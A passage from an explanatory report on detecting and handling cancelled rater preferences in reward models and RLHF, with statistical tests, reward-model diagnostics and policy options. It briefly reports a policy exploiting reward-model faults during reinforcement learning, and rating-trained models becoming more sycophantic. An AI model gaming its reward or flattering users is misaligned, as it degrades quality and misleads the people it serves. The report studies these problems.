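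In a second experiment, the test detected an effect of congressional candidates' gender (p ≈ 0.03), although the average effect was close to zero (p ≈ 0.9). The strongest patterns combined the candidate's gender and party with the respondent's own party or interest in politics.

These results show that a near-zero average can hide a real effect, but they don't show that respondents' preferences cancelled out. In the first immigration analysis, the largest patterns combined country of origin with education and with earlier trips to the United States. Respondents who all agreed could produce such patterns if they cared about origin only for some kinds of immigrants. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) uses the same immigration study to estimate how effects differ between respondents.

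Ham and colleagues' statistic is also poorly suited to detecting perfect cancellation, because it comes from a regression that keeps each combined effect smaller than the corresponding average effects and sets it to zero when those are all zero. The same test would work better with a different statistic, such as the variance of raters' totals.

To test for cancellation, the company could write two answers about the death penalty and make two versions of each, one that takes a stand and one that doesn't. For every comparison, a coin toss would decide which answer gets the stand. If stands made no difference to anyone, each rater would choose the answer with the stand half the time on average, however much the rater cared about length or accuracy. The number of times each rater chose it in 20 comparisons would then have a variance of 5 across raters, apart from sampling error. A much larger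 variance with an average near 10 would be strong evidence of cancellation.

Existing preference datasets rarely assign properties at random, so this test mostly requires new data. If several raters have judged the same pairs, a developer can instead shuffle the raters' codes within each pair. Shuffling keeps each pair's overall vote the same but breaks the link between a rater's choices on different pairs. If the raters' totals vary much more in the real data than in the shuffled data, the raters differ consistently.

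Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, used this kind of shuffle on explanations that four people wrote for their judgements of sentence pairs. The writers differed substantially more in the real data than in 5,000 shuffled versions. A program identified the writer correctly 57 per cent of the time from a single explanation and 96 per cent of the time from the average of 50. These differences were in labels and writing style, not in preferences between AI answers, but testing preference data also requires combining many observations from each person.

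### Avoiding false alarms

A developer who tests 31 features at the usual 5 per cent level should expect one or two false findings even if raters are indifferent to all of them. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests makes false findings less likely but weak splits harder to detect. Maurer and colleagues had up to 5,264 possible effects to estimate, and used a statistical model that shrinks small, uncertain effects strongly towards zero while leaving large, well-supported ones almost unchanged.

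Another safeguard is to look for features using half of the raters and confirm them with the other half. Movva and colleagues randomly split the raters with at least 200 comparisons each into two halves and estimated the spreads separately in each. The two rankings of the features had a correlation of 0.77, so the order was fairly stable, but some features are still likely to change rank.

Correlated features can cause false alarms that more data will not remove. In Community Alignment, the two most divisive features both concern prose. If their correlation were 0.5 and raters reacted only to the first, a regression on the second alone would still show a spread across raters of about 0.21, close to the published 0.22. The same problem arises with length and taking a stand. Adding one shared weight for length doesn't solve it, because raters respond to length differently, so each rater needs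 a separate slope for length too.

Before fitting their model, Maurer and colleagues grouped features with correlations above 0.5 and kept one from each group. This makes the results more stable, but the kept feature may represent any of the others in its group. A developer who finds a split should follow up with pairs that differ in only one feature.

Treating every choice as independent can also lead a developer to miss a cancellation. Suppose 500 raters make 20 choices each and come from a population split evenly between weights of +2 and −2. Ordinary regression would treat their choices as 10,000 separate pieces of evidence and give the pooled weight a standard error of 0.02. The true figure is about 0.07, because each rater's choices lean the same way. A sample with slightly too many supporters could then appear to show a clear preference. Grouping choices by rater when calculating standard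 errors avoids this.

### Too few labels per rater

If 12 per cent of pairs differ in a feature, a Community Alignment rater with the median 67 comparisons has only about eight chances to show a preference about it. An indifferent rater's estimated slope would then have a standard error of about 0.7. Step 3 removes this chance variation because the standard deviation of the raw estimates would be large even if no rater cared about the feature.

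Having few labels per rater can also hide a real split. A rater with a weight of +2 has a 36 per cent chance of choosing the same way all eight times, which makes the best-fitting slope infinite. If the software drops these raters, it loses many of those with the strongest preferences. Fitting all the raters in a single model avoids this, because the other raters' labels indicate how extreme a slope is likely to be. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* warns that the usual significance tests are unreliable when an estimated spread is close to zero, so a small test statistic doesn't rule out a larger spread.

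More labels per rater help this test most, because one label per person contains no information about whether that person is consistent. Barreto and colleagues reach a seemingly conflicting result because their aim is to predict preferences across a population. They prove a limit on how far a model's error on new people can exceed its error in training. For a fixed number of labels, the limit is lowest when each label comes from a different rater.

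Pairs of choices by the same person help detect a split among raters. A group of 500 raters who make 20 choices each provides 19 times as many of these pairs as a group of 5,000 raters who make two each.

Anthropic's public dataset can't support tests that follow individual raters. According to *MixDPO* (2026), the dataset came from about 115 raters and doesn't identify who made each choice. The paper treats it as relatively uniform compared with PRISM and Community Alignment, but only in terms of differences that researchers can observe.

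Even with codes, Movva and colleagues found the data for each Community Alignment rater too sparse to estimate many slopes reliably at once. They therefore adjusted predictions to individual raters on only the most divisive feature, which was the use of prose instead of lists. With 16 conversations from each rater, this improved a standard measure of predictive accuracy by 1.1 per cent. When there were only a few conversations per rater, choosing those with the sharpest contrast between prose and lists gave larger gains. A developer who suspects that preferences for a feature have cancelled out can similarly ask the same raters to judge more pairs that differ clearly in that feature.

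## Testing the reward model and the policy

A developer who finds that raters disagree about a property still needs to know whether the property affects the reward model's scores, and what happens to it when a policy trains on those scores. The developer can start by comparing the scores of the two answers in each contested pair. Evidence shows that these scores can differ substantially, even though opposite preferences might be expected to cancel and leave them about equal.

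### Decisive scores on contested pairs

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed individual raters' labels from two datasets. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, calling one answer slightly or significantly better or declaring a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer in about 12,000 pairs separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated a difference of at least two points as a significant preference.

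A pair counted as contested if raters preferred different answers and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested.

The researchers then trained reward models on each dataset, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained one version on the majority's choice in each pair and another on every rater's choice. For pairs held back from training, they recorded the win probability the model gave to whichever answer it scored higher, which would be 50 per cent if the scores were equal.

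| Raters' view of the pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most called it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Contested | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Contested, with significant preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

The models were about as confident on contested pairs as on agreed ones. Training on all the labels made them less confident on both. Only the ties had clearly smaller gaps in score.

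Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap between the reward model's scores could identify strongly contested pairs. If gaps carried no information, a randomly chosen contested pair would have a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair half the time. On MultiPref, the contested pair had the smaller gap 46 per cent of the time with majority labels and 44 per cent with all labels. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 48 and 49 per cent. A developer who searches for disputes by collecting near-ties in the scores would do no better than by picking pairs at random.

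AI judges behaved similarly. When comparing two answers, a judge picked a winner in 74 per cent of contested MultiPref pairs and 73 per cent of agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner in 57 per cent of contested pairs and 65 per cent of agreed ones, but it picked one as often in strongly contested pairs as in agreed ones.

The judge also had consistent preferences where raters disagreed. When raters were split between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the compliant answer 68 per cent of the time and the refusal 18 per cent. When both answers refused, it usually preferred one that encouraged the user to seek professional help and usually rejected one that plainly said it could not comply. For ambiguous requests, it gave answers that covered several interpretations an average score of 8.5 out of 10, and answers that asked the user to clarify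 an average of 6.9.

These leanings can affect which models look best. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts in the public benchmark WildBench that their own detector rated most divisive. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's AI judge always preferred compliance. The judges date from 2024, so newer ones may lean differently.

### What the raters disagreed about

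The team read 100 contested pairs from each dataset to find out why raters disagreed, and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check that they applied the list consistently. A pair could have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request had several valid interpretations | 20% | 22% |
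| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of limited abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors that raters missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |

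Most disagreements concerned style or the meaning of the request, and few came from mistakes. This supports the view that rater disagreement is more than noise. It does not show that raters' preferences for a property cancelled out, because that depends on their choices across many pairs, not on whether they disagreed over the two answers in a given pair. For example, raters can disagree about length in thousands of pairs while a clear majority prefers longer answers.

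The table includes refusals, which is consistent with their being a serious candidate for cancellation. It does not include political slant, probably because few ordinary requests involve politics. The samples were also too small to find rare causes.

### How a property can cancel when scores don't tie

A reward model can give one answer a clearly higher score than another even when rater disagreement has cancelled out a property, if the answers also differ in something else. Suppose answer A takes a stand and is 300 words longer than answer B. As in the earlier example, raters give each extra hundred words a weight of 0.2, so length adds 0.6 to A's log-odds. Supporters of taking a stand, at +2, choose A 93 per cent of the time, and opponents, at −2, choose it 20 per cent of the time. A therefore gets about 56 per cent of the votes. But a reward model that gives the stand no weight and length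 its full weight will predict 65 per cent, entirely because A is longer.

This explanation is a hypothesis, and it can't cover every contested pair. Raters disagree most often about length and format themselves in HelpSteer2, and about length in MultiPref. In those pairs, the reward model may instead have learned the majority's taste, which is majority override.

The way the researchers sorted pairs may also have hidden a real difference. A pair counted as contested only if at least one rater had a significant preference, while agreed pairs could include ones where every rater's preference was slight, so the answers in contested pairs may differ more. Raters may also have disagreed by chance. If each of four raters had a 75 per cent chance of choosing A, all four would agree only 32 per cent of the time. Many "contested" pairs could therefore have a clear favourite, and a decisive score would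 be correct for those pairs.

A developer could test the hypothesis by rewriting the answers in each pair to match in length and format, then scoring them again. If the hypothesis is right, the score gaps should shrink sharply in pairs where raters disputed some cancelled property, and less in agreed pairs, where one answer is still better for reasons that everyone shares. Small gaps should then identify contested pairs better than chance. If the gaps in contested pairs stay as large as before, length and format were not responsible. New votes on the rewritten pairs would show whether raters are still divided.

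In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found that raters voted on opposite sides in 46 per cent of MultiPref pairs. This is higher than the figure Zhang's team reported because Wang's team also counted slight preferences. When asked only about harmlessness, raters agreed completely in 87 per cent of pairs, perhaps because few ordinary answers are harmful. The paper's new reward model outputs a range of scores, so the paper does not settle whether current single-score models are still as decisive on contested pairs.

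### Rewriting one property

The most direct way to measure a reward model's weight on a property is to change that property in an answer and see how much the score changes. The company could take 500 answers that take a side on the death penalty, have a language model rewrite each one to lay out both positions without taking a side, and compare the scores.

The rewriting model will change other things as well. It may correct the grammar, shorten sentences or replace an unusual phrase with a common one, and any of these may affect the reward model's score. *RATE* (2024) handles the problem with a second rewrite that reverses the original change. In the paper's example, GPT-4o turns a negative film review into a positive one and then back. If the rewrites changed only the sentiment, the twice-rewritten review should score like the original.

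Suppose the company's original answers average 4.0, rewrites that remove the stand average 4.6, and second rewrites that restore it average 4.5. Comparing the originals with the first rewrites suggests that the reward model penalises a stand by 0.6. But rewriting the originals twice raised their average by 0.5. Comparing the two sets of rewrites, which both have the language model's polish, gives a penalty of only 0.1. This correction works well if both rewrites introduce similar accidental changes, and poorly if, say, adding a stand also makes the prose more forceful.

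*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses rewrites to train reward models, calls these rewrites approximations because ideal ones are unattainable. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to hold constant. For example, admitting doubt usually takes an extra sentence. If the developer cuts another sentence to keep the length the same, the test measures the effect of doubt alone, which is better for detecting cancellation. Otherwise, it measures the combined effect of doubt and the added length, which is closer to the reward the policy will receive.

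A small average score change can hide opposite effects on different prompts, as with the pooled weights discussed earlier. The developer should look at the spread of the score changes and repeat the test by topic and by prompt wording.

### Regressing scores on features

Regression can measure many properties at once without rewriting any text. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) used Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 pairs. GPT-4 Turbo marked whether each text had each of 19 features, such as harmlessness, eloquence and positive sentiment. The researchers then compared texts with the same prompt to estimate how many points each feature added to the reward model's score.

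They ran this on two small public reward models trained on the same datasets, except that the later one was also trained on Anthropic's. The effect of harmlessness was −0.85 without Anthropic's data and +2.09 with it, while the effect of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The later model's scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2, so two points is a substantial effect.

When raters' opposing preferences may have cancelled out, this kind of before-and-after comparison could show whether their evenly split choices removed a leaning inherited from the base model or left it in place.

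Correlated properties are as hard to separate here as they are in raters' choices. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of completeness and conciseness. Complete answers usually need some elaboration, so few answers are both complete and concise, and the data contain little information about how much each quality matters. Revel and colleagues removed any feature if the other features predicted more than 80 per cent of its variation, so they had no estimates for the removed features.

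The choice of prompts can also make a regression misleading. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts who ask specialised questions and like technical answers, while other users ask simpler questions and don't like technical answers. When people rate answers to their own prompts, the reward model can learn to reward jargon only for specialised questions. The average effect of jargon on the reward then depends on the share of specialised questions in the developer's test.

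In 26 per cent of the pairs in Anthropic's dataset, the later reward model still preferred the answer that the rater had rejected. GPT-4 Turbo also often disagreed with the rater on these pairs, and Revel and colleagues attribute part of the problem to noise in the labels. But each pair has only one human label, so nobody can tell from the data which of these pairs would have divided a larger group of raters.

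### Looking inside the model

Both methods test the reward model only through its inputs and outputs. Sparse autoencoders, which Movva's team used to find features in the differences between answers, can also separate a reward model's internal activity into recurring signals. A developer can then remove one signal while the model processes an answer and measure how much the score changes.

Such searches usually begin with the signals that change the score most, which would put a cancelled property near the bottom of the list, so the developer has to begin with the property. For example, the developer could run the reward model on answers that take a stand and answers that don't, and look for a signal that is active only when there is a stand. If the signal exists but removing it leaves the score unchanged, the reward model can detect the stand but gives it no weight. That rules out one of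 the four explanations for a zero weight, that the model could not recognise the property.

Failing to find a signal for a property is much weaker evidence than finding one, because the model may spread the property over several signals or the autoencoder may have missed it. Removing a signal can also disturb other properties that share it, so a rewriting test is needed to confirm the result.

### Models that output a range of scores

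Some reward models give each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score. Two answers can then have the same average but very different spreads, and a wide spread might indicate rater disagreement that the average does not show.

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced two models for learning from choices with hidden context. One gives each answer a mean and a standard deviation, and the chance that A beats B is the chance that a random draw from A's bell curve exceeds one from B's. The other gives each answer a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores, which allows distributions with more than one peak. In their simulation, a hidden coin toss decided the value of every answer above 0.8, and the models correctly gave those answers a wide spread.

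To summarise a whole dataset, the researchers calculate an explained variance:

variance of the answers' mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within each answer's distribution)

A value near 1 means that the answers themselves account for nearly all the variation. Hidden context lowers it, as the drop on Anthropic's pooled data showed. The full results for both versions were:

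| Training labels | Mean and standard deviation | Evenly spaced scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The value 0.53 is the pooled figure in one version and the harmlessness figure in the other, so no fixed value indicates a conflict. A developer can compare datasets only by using the same version for each.

The spread is also hard to interpret because either disagreement or confusion among raters can widen it. When supporters and opponents split evenly over a stand, the vote is 50–50, and the formula gives 50 per cent for equal means whatever the standard deviations are. The model can therefore learn the spread only from pairs that also differ in something else. As the earlier calculation showed, an extra correct fact sways fewer choices when the answers also differ over the stand. The model can fit this weaker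 effect by widening the spread of answers that take a stand. It would do the same if raters found such answers confusing and chose more randomly.

Drawing each answer's score independently causes another problem. If both answers take the same stand, a supporter likes both and an opponent dislikes both, so the disagreement cancels out of the comparison and the extra fact has its full effect. Independent draws instead add the two wide spreads together, so the model predicts that the fact matters least in these pairs.

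Zhang and colleagues partly corrected for this by letting the two scores move together during training, and more closely when many raters had called the pair a tie. They also used every rater's label and distinguished slight from significant preferences. Given a strongly contested pair and an agreed one, their version picked out the contested pair 62 per cent of the time on MultiPref and 58 per cent on HelpSteer2. Siththaranjan's version did so 55 and 57 per cent of the time, and predicted choices much less accurately. A third model, which predicted how raters would distribute their scores from 1 to 5, reached 65 per cent on HelpSteer2. These detectors beat the single-score models but still make many mistakes.

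Wang and colleagues went further by allowing a distribution of any shape. Their model uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, to turn random noise into a score. Running it 32 times on one answer gives a distribution of scores. This distribution had separate peaks for 38 per cent of the HelpSteer2 answers that raters scored similarly for helpfulness, and for 63 per cent of those that received both low and high ratings.

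So the model responded to disagreement, but it would give false alarms on more than a third of the answers that raters agreed on. Separate peaks for one answer also don't show that raters prefer different answers, because strict and lenient raters can still agree on which answer is better.

Another of their results suggests that the spread includes the model's uncertainty. On a test with mathematics problems, they discarded the 30 per cent of decisions on which the model's scores overlapped most, which raised accuracy from 51 to 57 per cent. The problems have correct answers, so the overlap mostly reflects difficulty rather than people's values.

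### What choices reveal about the spread

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that choices alone don't fully determine either the mean or the standard deviation. Adding a constant to every mean doesn't change the choices the model predicts. Neither does doubling every mean and every standard deviation, so a standard deviation of 2 has no meaning by itself.

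Neither of these changes affects explained variance, because doubling everything multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by four, and adding one constant to all the means leaves their variance unchanged. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out a different shift that does affect it. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so the model can add one amount to the means of all the answers for one prompt and a different amount for another without changing its predictions. These additions change the variance of the means across prompts. A developer should therefore calculate explained variance among answers to the same prompt and then average over prompts.

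Fang and colleagues solve the scale problem by adding two labels to each answer, which record whether it passes a low and a high threshold of quality. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If an answer has an 84 per cent chance of passing the low one and a 16 per cent chance of passing the high one, each threshold lies one standard deviation from the mean, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. If the chances are 69 and 31 per cent, each threshold lies half a standard deviation from the mean. The mean is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is 1.

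Without the extra labels, the learned means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, so the standard deviations added little information. With the labels, the correlation was weaker, and a model trained on MultiPref reached up to 82 per cent accuracy on a standard benchmark, compared with 73 per cent without them.

However, Fang and colleagues took the threshold labels from another reward model or from AI judges. These labels fix the scale but contain no information about disagreement between people. A developer looking for cancellation would want several people to rate each answer as good, acceptable or bad. Even then, a wide spread could come from individual raters who waver rather than from lasting disagreement between them. Saravanan and colleagues proved that anonymous votes can't reveal persistent disagreement, and their proof applies to any model trained on those votes. A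 wide spread is therefore best treated as a reason to collect several choices from each rater and keep them linked.

### A combined check

None of these tests can establish cancellation by itself. The check proposed below combines evidence about raters with evidence about the model. It extends a comparison by Siththaranjan's team, which trained models on helpfulness labels, on harmlessness labels, and on both.

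1. Use part of each rater's choices to estimate the rater's slope on the property, and sort raters into supporters and opponents.
2. Using only the remaining choices, train one reward model on everyone, one on supporters and one on opponents. Start all of them from the same base model with the same settings.
3. Train two more models on random halves of the raters, as a control.
4. Measure each model's weight on the property with two-way rewrites, and do the same for a property that nobody disputes.

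The first two steps need to use different choices. Suppose 1,000 indifferent raters each make ten choices, and the developer sorts the raters into two groups by which kind of answer they chose more often. Training on the same ten choices would then give the groups weights of about +0.5 and −0.5 by chance. Training on new choices from the same people would give both groups weights near zero.

Here are invented results for the company's death-penalty case, with 500 supporters and 500 opponents:

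| Reward model trained on | Weight on taking a stand | Weight on one extra correct fact |
|---|---|---|
| All raters | +0.02 | +0.7 |
| Supporters | +1.9 | +1.0 |
| Opponents | −1.8 | +1.0 |
| A random half of raters | +0.07 | +0.7 |
| The other random half | −0.04 | +0.7 |

The pooled reward model gives the stand no weight, while the models trained on each camp give it strong weights with opposite signs. The models trained on random halves of the raters show that training on fewer raters does not cause this pattern. The last column confirms that all five models can learn a shared preference. It also shows the expected drop from 1.0 to 0.7 from pooling raters who disagree about something else.

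Other causes of a zero weight would produce different results:

| Explanation | Raters' own choices | Pooled model | Models for each camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Split evenly | Near zero | Opposite signs |
| Indifference | No consistent split | Near zero | Both near zero |
| The model can't detect the property | Split | Near zero | Both near zero |
| The answers never differed in it | No relevant choices | Usually near zero | Similar to the pooled model |

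Majority override would also give opposite signs for the two camps, but the pooled weight would be clearly positive or negative.

The check is weaker when preferences are mild. If the camps' weights are +0.5 and −0.5 and raters are sorted by ten choices each, about 22 per cent of them would land in the wrong camp. The two models would then learn weights of about +0.27 and −0.27. Collecting more choices per rater, or asking raters directly what they want, would bring the learned weights closer to the true ones.

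A leaning inherited from the base model could shift all five weights in the same direction. If it added 0.3 to each, the pooled weight would be clearly positive even though the raters' preferences cancelled out. The difference between the weights in the two camps' models would stay about the same, so the developer should report it alongside the pooled weight. The developer should also run the rewriting test on the reward model used in training, because a smaller experimental model may have learned something different.

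### Measuring drift in the policy

Training can change how often a property appears even if the reward ignores it, so a developer also needs to check the policy itself. The developer can give the same prompts to the reference model and several saved versions of the policy, then measure the share of each model's answers that have the property. Plotting this share against the policy's distance from the reference model helps in comparing training runs, since runs with the same number of steps can move the policy very different distances.

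A cheap preview needs no training. In best-of-n sampling, the reference model writes n answers to each prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Raising n applies more pressure from the reward. In the earlier invented example, the reward favoured length and ignored caveats, which were more common in long answers. Best-of-n sampling from that example's reference model would give:

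| Answers per prompt | Long answers chosen | Caveats in chosen answers | Caveats in long chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 40% | 50% |
| 4 | 94% | 47.5% | 50% |
| 16 | Nearly 100% | 50% | 50% |

The share of answers with caveats rises by two-thirds overall but stays the same among long answers, which suggests indirect drift caused by answers getting longer. If caveats also became more common among answers of similar length, the reward model might be rewarding caveats directly or rewarding something else that goes with them.

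Comparing the reward models from the combined check can show how much each camp loses when the pooled model ignores the property. If the reference model takes a stand in 20 per cent of its answers and the answers are otherwise equally good, the best of four answers would take a stand about 59 per cent of the time under the supporters' model, less than 1 per cent under the opponents' model, and 20 per cent under the pooled model. These figures assume that whether an answer takes a stand always decides its score in the two camps' models.

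Best-of-n sampling can't replace a test on the trained policy. Fang and colleagues used several reward models both to pick the best of n answers and to train a small Llama model with reinforcement learning, then scored the results with a larger reward model. Three of their comparison models performed similarly in best-of-n sampling, but answer quality quickly fell when two of them were used for reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute the fall to the policy exploiting faults in the reward. They measured only overall quality, but an individual property could plausibly drift in the same way without showing up in best-of-n sampling.

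With 1,000 independent answers and a share near 30 per cent, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. The difference between the shares in two such samples has a standard error of about 2 points, so a change of 5 points would be fairly clear. Ten answers to each of 100 prompts provide less information than one answer to each of 1,000 prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. The developer should also repeat the training with different random seeds, since a habit can spread in one run and not in another.

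An AI judge can do the counting if people check a sample of its labels. It should label only whether the property is present, because asking it which answer is better would bring in the leanings that Zhang and colleagues found. For political properties, the developer should keep separate counts for prompts that sound conservative and prompts that sound liberal, because a policy that agrees with each user can show no change in the overall count.

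## Deciding what to do with a cancelled property

Suppose the company's tests confirm that half its raters give a weight of +2 to taking a stand on disputed questions and the other half give it −2. The pooled reward model gives it no weight, so the policy takes a stand in 20 per cent of its answers, as the reference model did. The company can accept that figure or aim for another, but it should first consider whether raters' preferences ought to decide the matter.

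### Splits that a vote should not settle

In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that accuracy, honesty and lawfulness should limit what a chatbot does, whatever raters prefer. Their reason is that people say they want accurate and honest AI but often reward agreement when they judge a particular answer. They would measure accuracy with calibration tests and forecasting scores, and honesty by checking whether a model's stated confidence still matches its internal probabilities when someone rewords the question.

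On this view, when partisan feelings weaken the reward for a true statement, the developer should add a separate reward for accuracy instead of looking for a compromise between the parties. OpenAI handles part of this problem with a rule on how its models should treat false or unsupported premises, which it clarified in August 2026 (*Model Release Notes*, 2026).

Admitting factual doubt is mostly a matter of accuracy, because a developer can compare how sure a chatbot sounds with how often it is right. Refusals are only partly a matter of accuracy. An even split among raters is a poor reason to help, because the people a dangerous answer would harm are rarely among the raters.

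These limits can also be disputed. Kazeev and Phan would stop a chatbot from helping with bribes even where people treat bribery as an ordinary way to get things done, and they acknowledge the objection that their limits reflect a particular culture. The objection is weaker against accuracy, which can be checked independently of the raters. There is no such check on whether a chatbot should share an opinion on the death penalty, so raters' disagreement on that question deserves respect.

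### The options compared

The table applies each option to the company's case, with β at 1 where training uses a penalty.

| Option | Answers that take a stand | What the company needs | Who decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the reference model's share | 20%, unless it drifts | Regular counts | Whoever chose the earlier training text | Mostly theory |
| Write a rule for balance | Almost none, unless the user asks | A rule and tests that the policy follows it | The company | Audits of older models |
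| Let users choose | Nearly all for some users, almost none for others | A setting, or choices from each user | Each user | Mostly simulated raters |
| Train on the camps' average reward | 20% | Rater codes | Raters, counted equally | Simulated raters |
| Train on the worst-off camp's reward | 3% to 65%, depending on the zero point | Rater codes and a zero point | Whoever sets the zero point | Simulated raters |
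| Drop contested pairs | About 20%, plus any inherited leaning | Several raters per pair | Whoever trained the base model | Simulated raters and toxicity ratings |
| Ask about the principle | Depends on the replies | A survey | The people surveyed and whoever words the question | Pilot studies |

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three aims for AI meant to serve people with different values. Under Overton pluralism, an answer presents the range of reasonable views. Under steerable pluralism, the model adopts the perspective a user asks for. Under distributional pluralism, the model expresses each view about as often as the population holds it. Overton pluralism takes a side on this property, although it sounds neutral, because the property's opponents want answers to lay out both positions.

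### Keeping the reference model's share

If the policy takes a stand in 20 per cent of its answers, supporters get their preferred kind of answer 27 per cent of the time and opponents get theirs 73 per cent of the time. The average of the two is 50 per cent, however often the policy takes a stand. Barreto and colleagues make a similar point about a 51–49 split. Always giving the majority's answer leaves 49 per cent of users unhappy every time, while mixing the answers leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

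This option needs no new preference data, and the earlier argument that indifference can be fair supports it. But the people who chose the earlier training text would still have set the 20 per cent figure, probably without noticing, and the company would have to keep counting stands in case the share drifts.

The policy formula is the main support for this option, because the drift experiments didn't test a property that real raters had split on.

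### Settling it by a written rule

The company could instead write a rule such as "Lay out the main positions, and give an opinion only if the user asks." An AI judge would check answers against the rule during training, so the company would no longer rely on the reward model for this property. People who want opinions would have to ask for them, so the default would favor people who don't.

OpenAI publishes rules of this kind in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists two relevant ones from the February 2025 version: to assume an objective point of view, and to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. Both are "user-level" rules, which means users can override them.

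OpenAI also tests for political bias. According to the news article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, three things count as faults in these tests: acting as if ChatGPT had its own political opinions, amplifying a user's emotional political language, and covering only one side of a contested topic. In the company's case, these criteria would favour the opponents. The article also criticises OpenAI for never defining "bias".

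A written rule can make finer distinctions than a single weight. Under OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, the chatbot should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who just asks, but refuse if the person wants to build one. The Model Spec also requires a short disclaimer with legal, medical and financial advice. Raters might well disagree about both rules.

Models don't always follow such rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' published rules. The best Anthropic model averaged 84 per cent and the best OpenAI model 79 per cent. OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions, but GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages matter less than the need to test each rule separately.

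The main advantage of a rule is that the public can read it and object, which they can't do when a property has cancelled to zero inside a reward model. The main drawback is that a rule moves the choice from raters to the developer, who can revise it at any time. For example, Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that in October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values and retired most of its detailed style guidance.

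In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI writes that it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". It is less clear how much the public has shaped the Model Spec's rules. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, but acknowledges that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. A rule favouring balance on politics has some independent support, since Stray and colleagues found that liberals and conservatives in their study approved of balanced answers about equally.

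### Letting users choose

If the company knows which camp each user belongs to, it can give each user the kind of answer that person would choose 88 per cent of the time, instead of 50 per cent on average, which is a far larger gain than any other option offers.

The simplest method is a setting that lets each user choose. Another is to show each new user three pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair takes a stand and the other doesn't, and follow the majority of the user's three choices. This would put 96 per cent of users in the right camp. Inferring a user's preferences on many properties at once takes more data. Barreto and colleagues found that their low-rank model adapted well to a new user with about 30 ranked pairs. When it picked the best of up to 40 answers, simulated users preferred its picks to the pooled model's, and its lead grew with the number of answers. Two older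 language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, predicted these users' choices no better than chance when given ten examples in the prompt.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer can't fully adapt to some new users from their choices alone, even with unlimited examples. The transformer averages a user's choices and multiplies the result by fixed numbers, but the average levels off as preferences get stronger. With choices coded +1 and −1, a preference weight of 2 gives an average of 0.76 and a weight of 4 gives 0.96. A multiplier that turns 0.76 into 2 would turn 0.96 into only 2.5 instead of 4. Adding response times solves the problem in the paper's model, because people decide faster when they have a strong preference.

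The limit matters little for the company, because the simple transformer would still get the direction of a preference about stands right, and methods such as logistic regression don't have its flaw.

A more serious worry is that a personalised chatbot may reinforce users' views. The evidence for this is indirect. Training on participants' ratings made the PRISM-X models more sycophantic. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists excessive personalisation and the targeted manipulation of models built for particular groups among the unsolved problems.

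One response is to personalise style but not politics. OpenAI's bias tests fit this approach, since they penalise a chatbot for amplifying a user's political language. Kazeev and Phan would personalise value trade-offs as well as language, tone and conventions, as long as the answers stay accurate, honest and lawful.

The important distinction for the company is between letting users choose whether to hear opinions and letting them choose which opinions to hear. Users who make only the first choice may still hear opinions they dislike, so it doesn't guarantee that their views are confirmed. A system that learns from ratings can confuse the two, because a user who approves only of opinions they agree with will look like someone who wants opinions in general. An explicit setting for whether to hear opinions avoids this confusion, and the company doesn't have to store guesses about users' politics.

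### Training for the worst-off group

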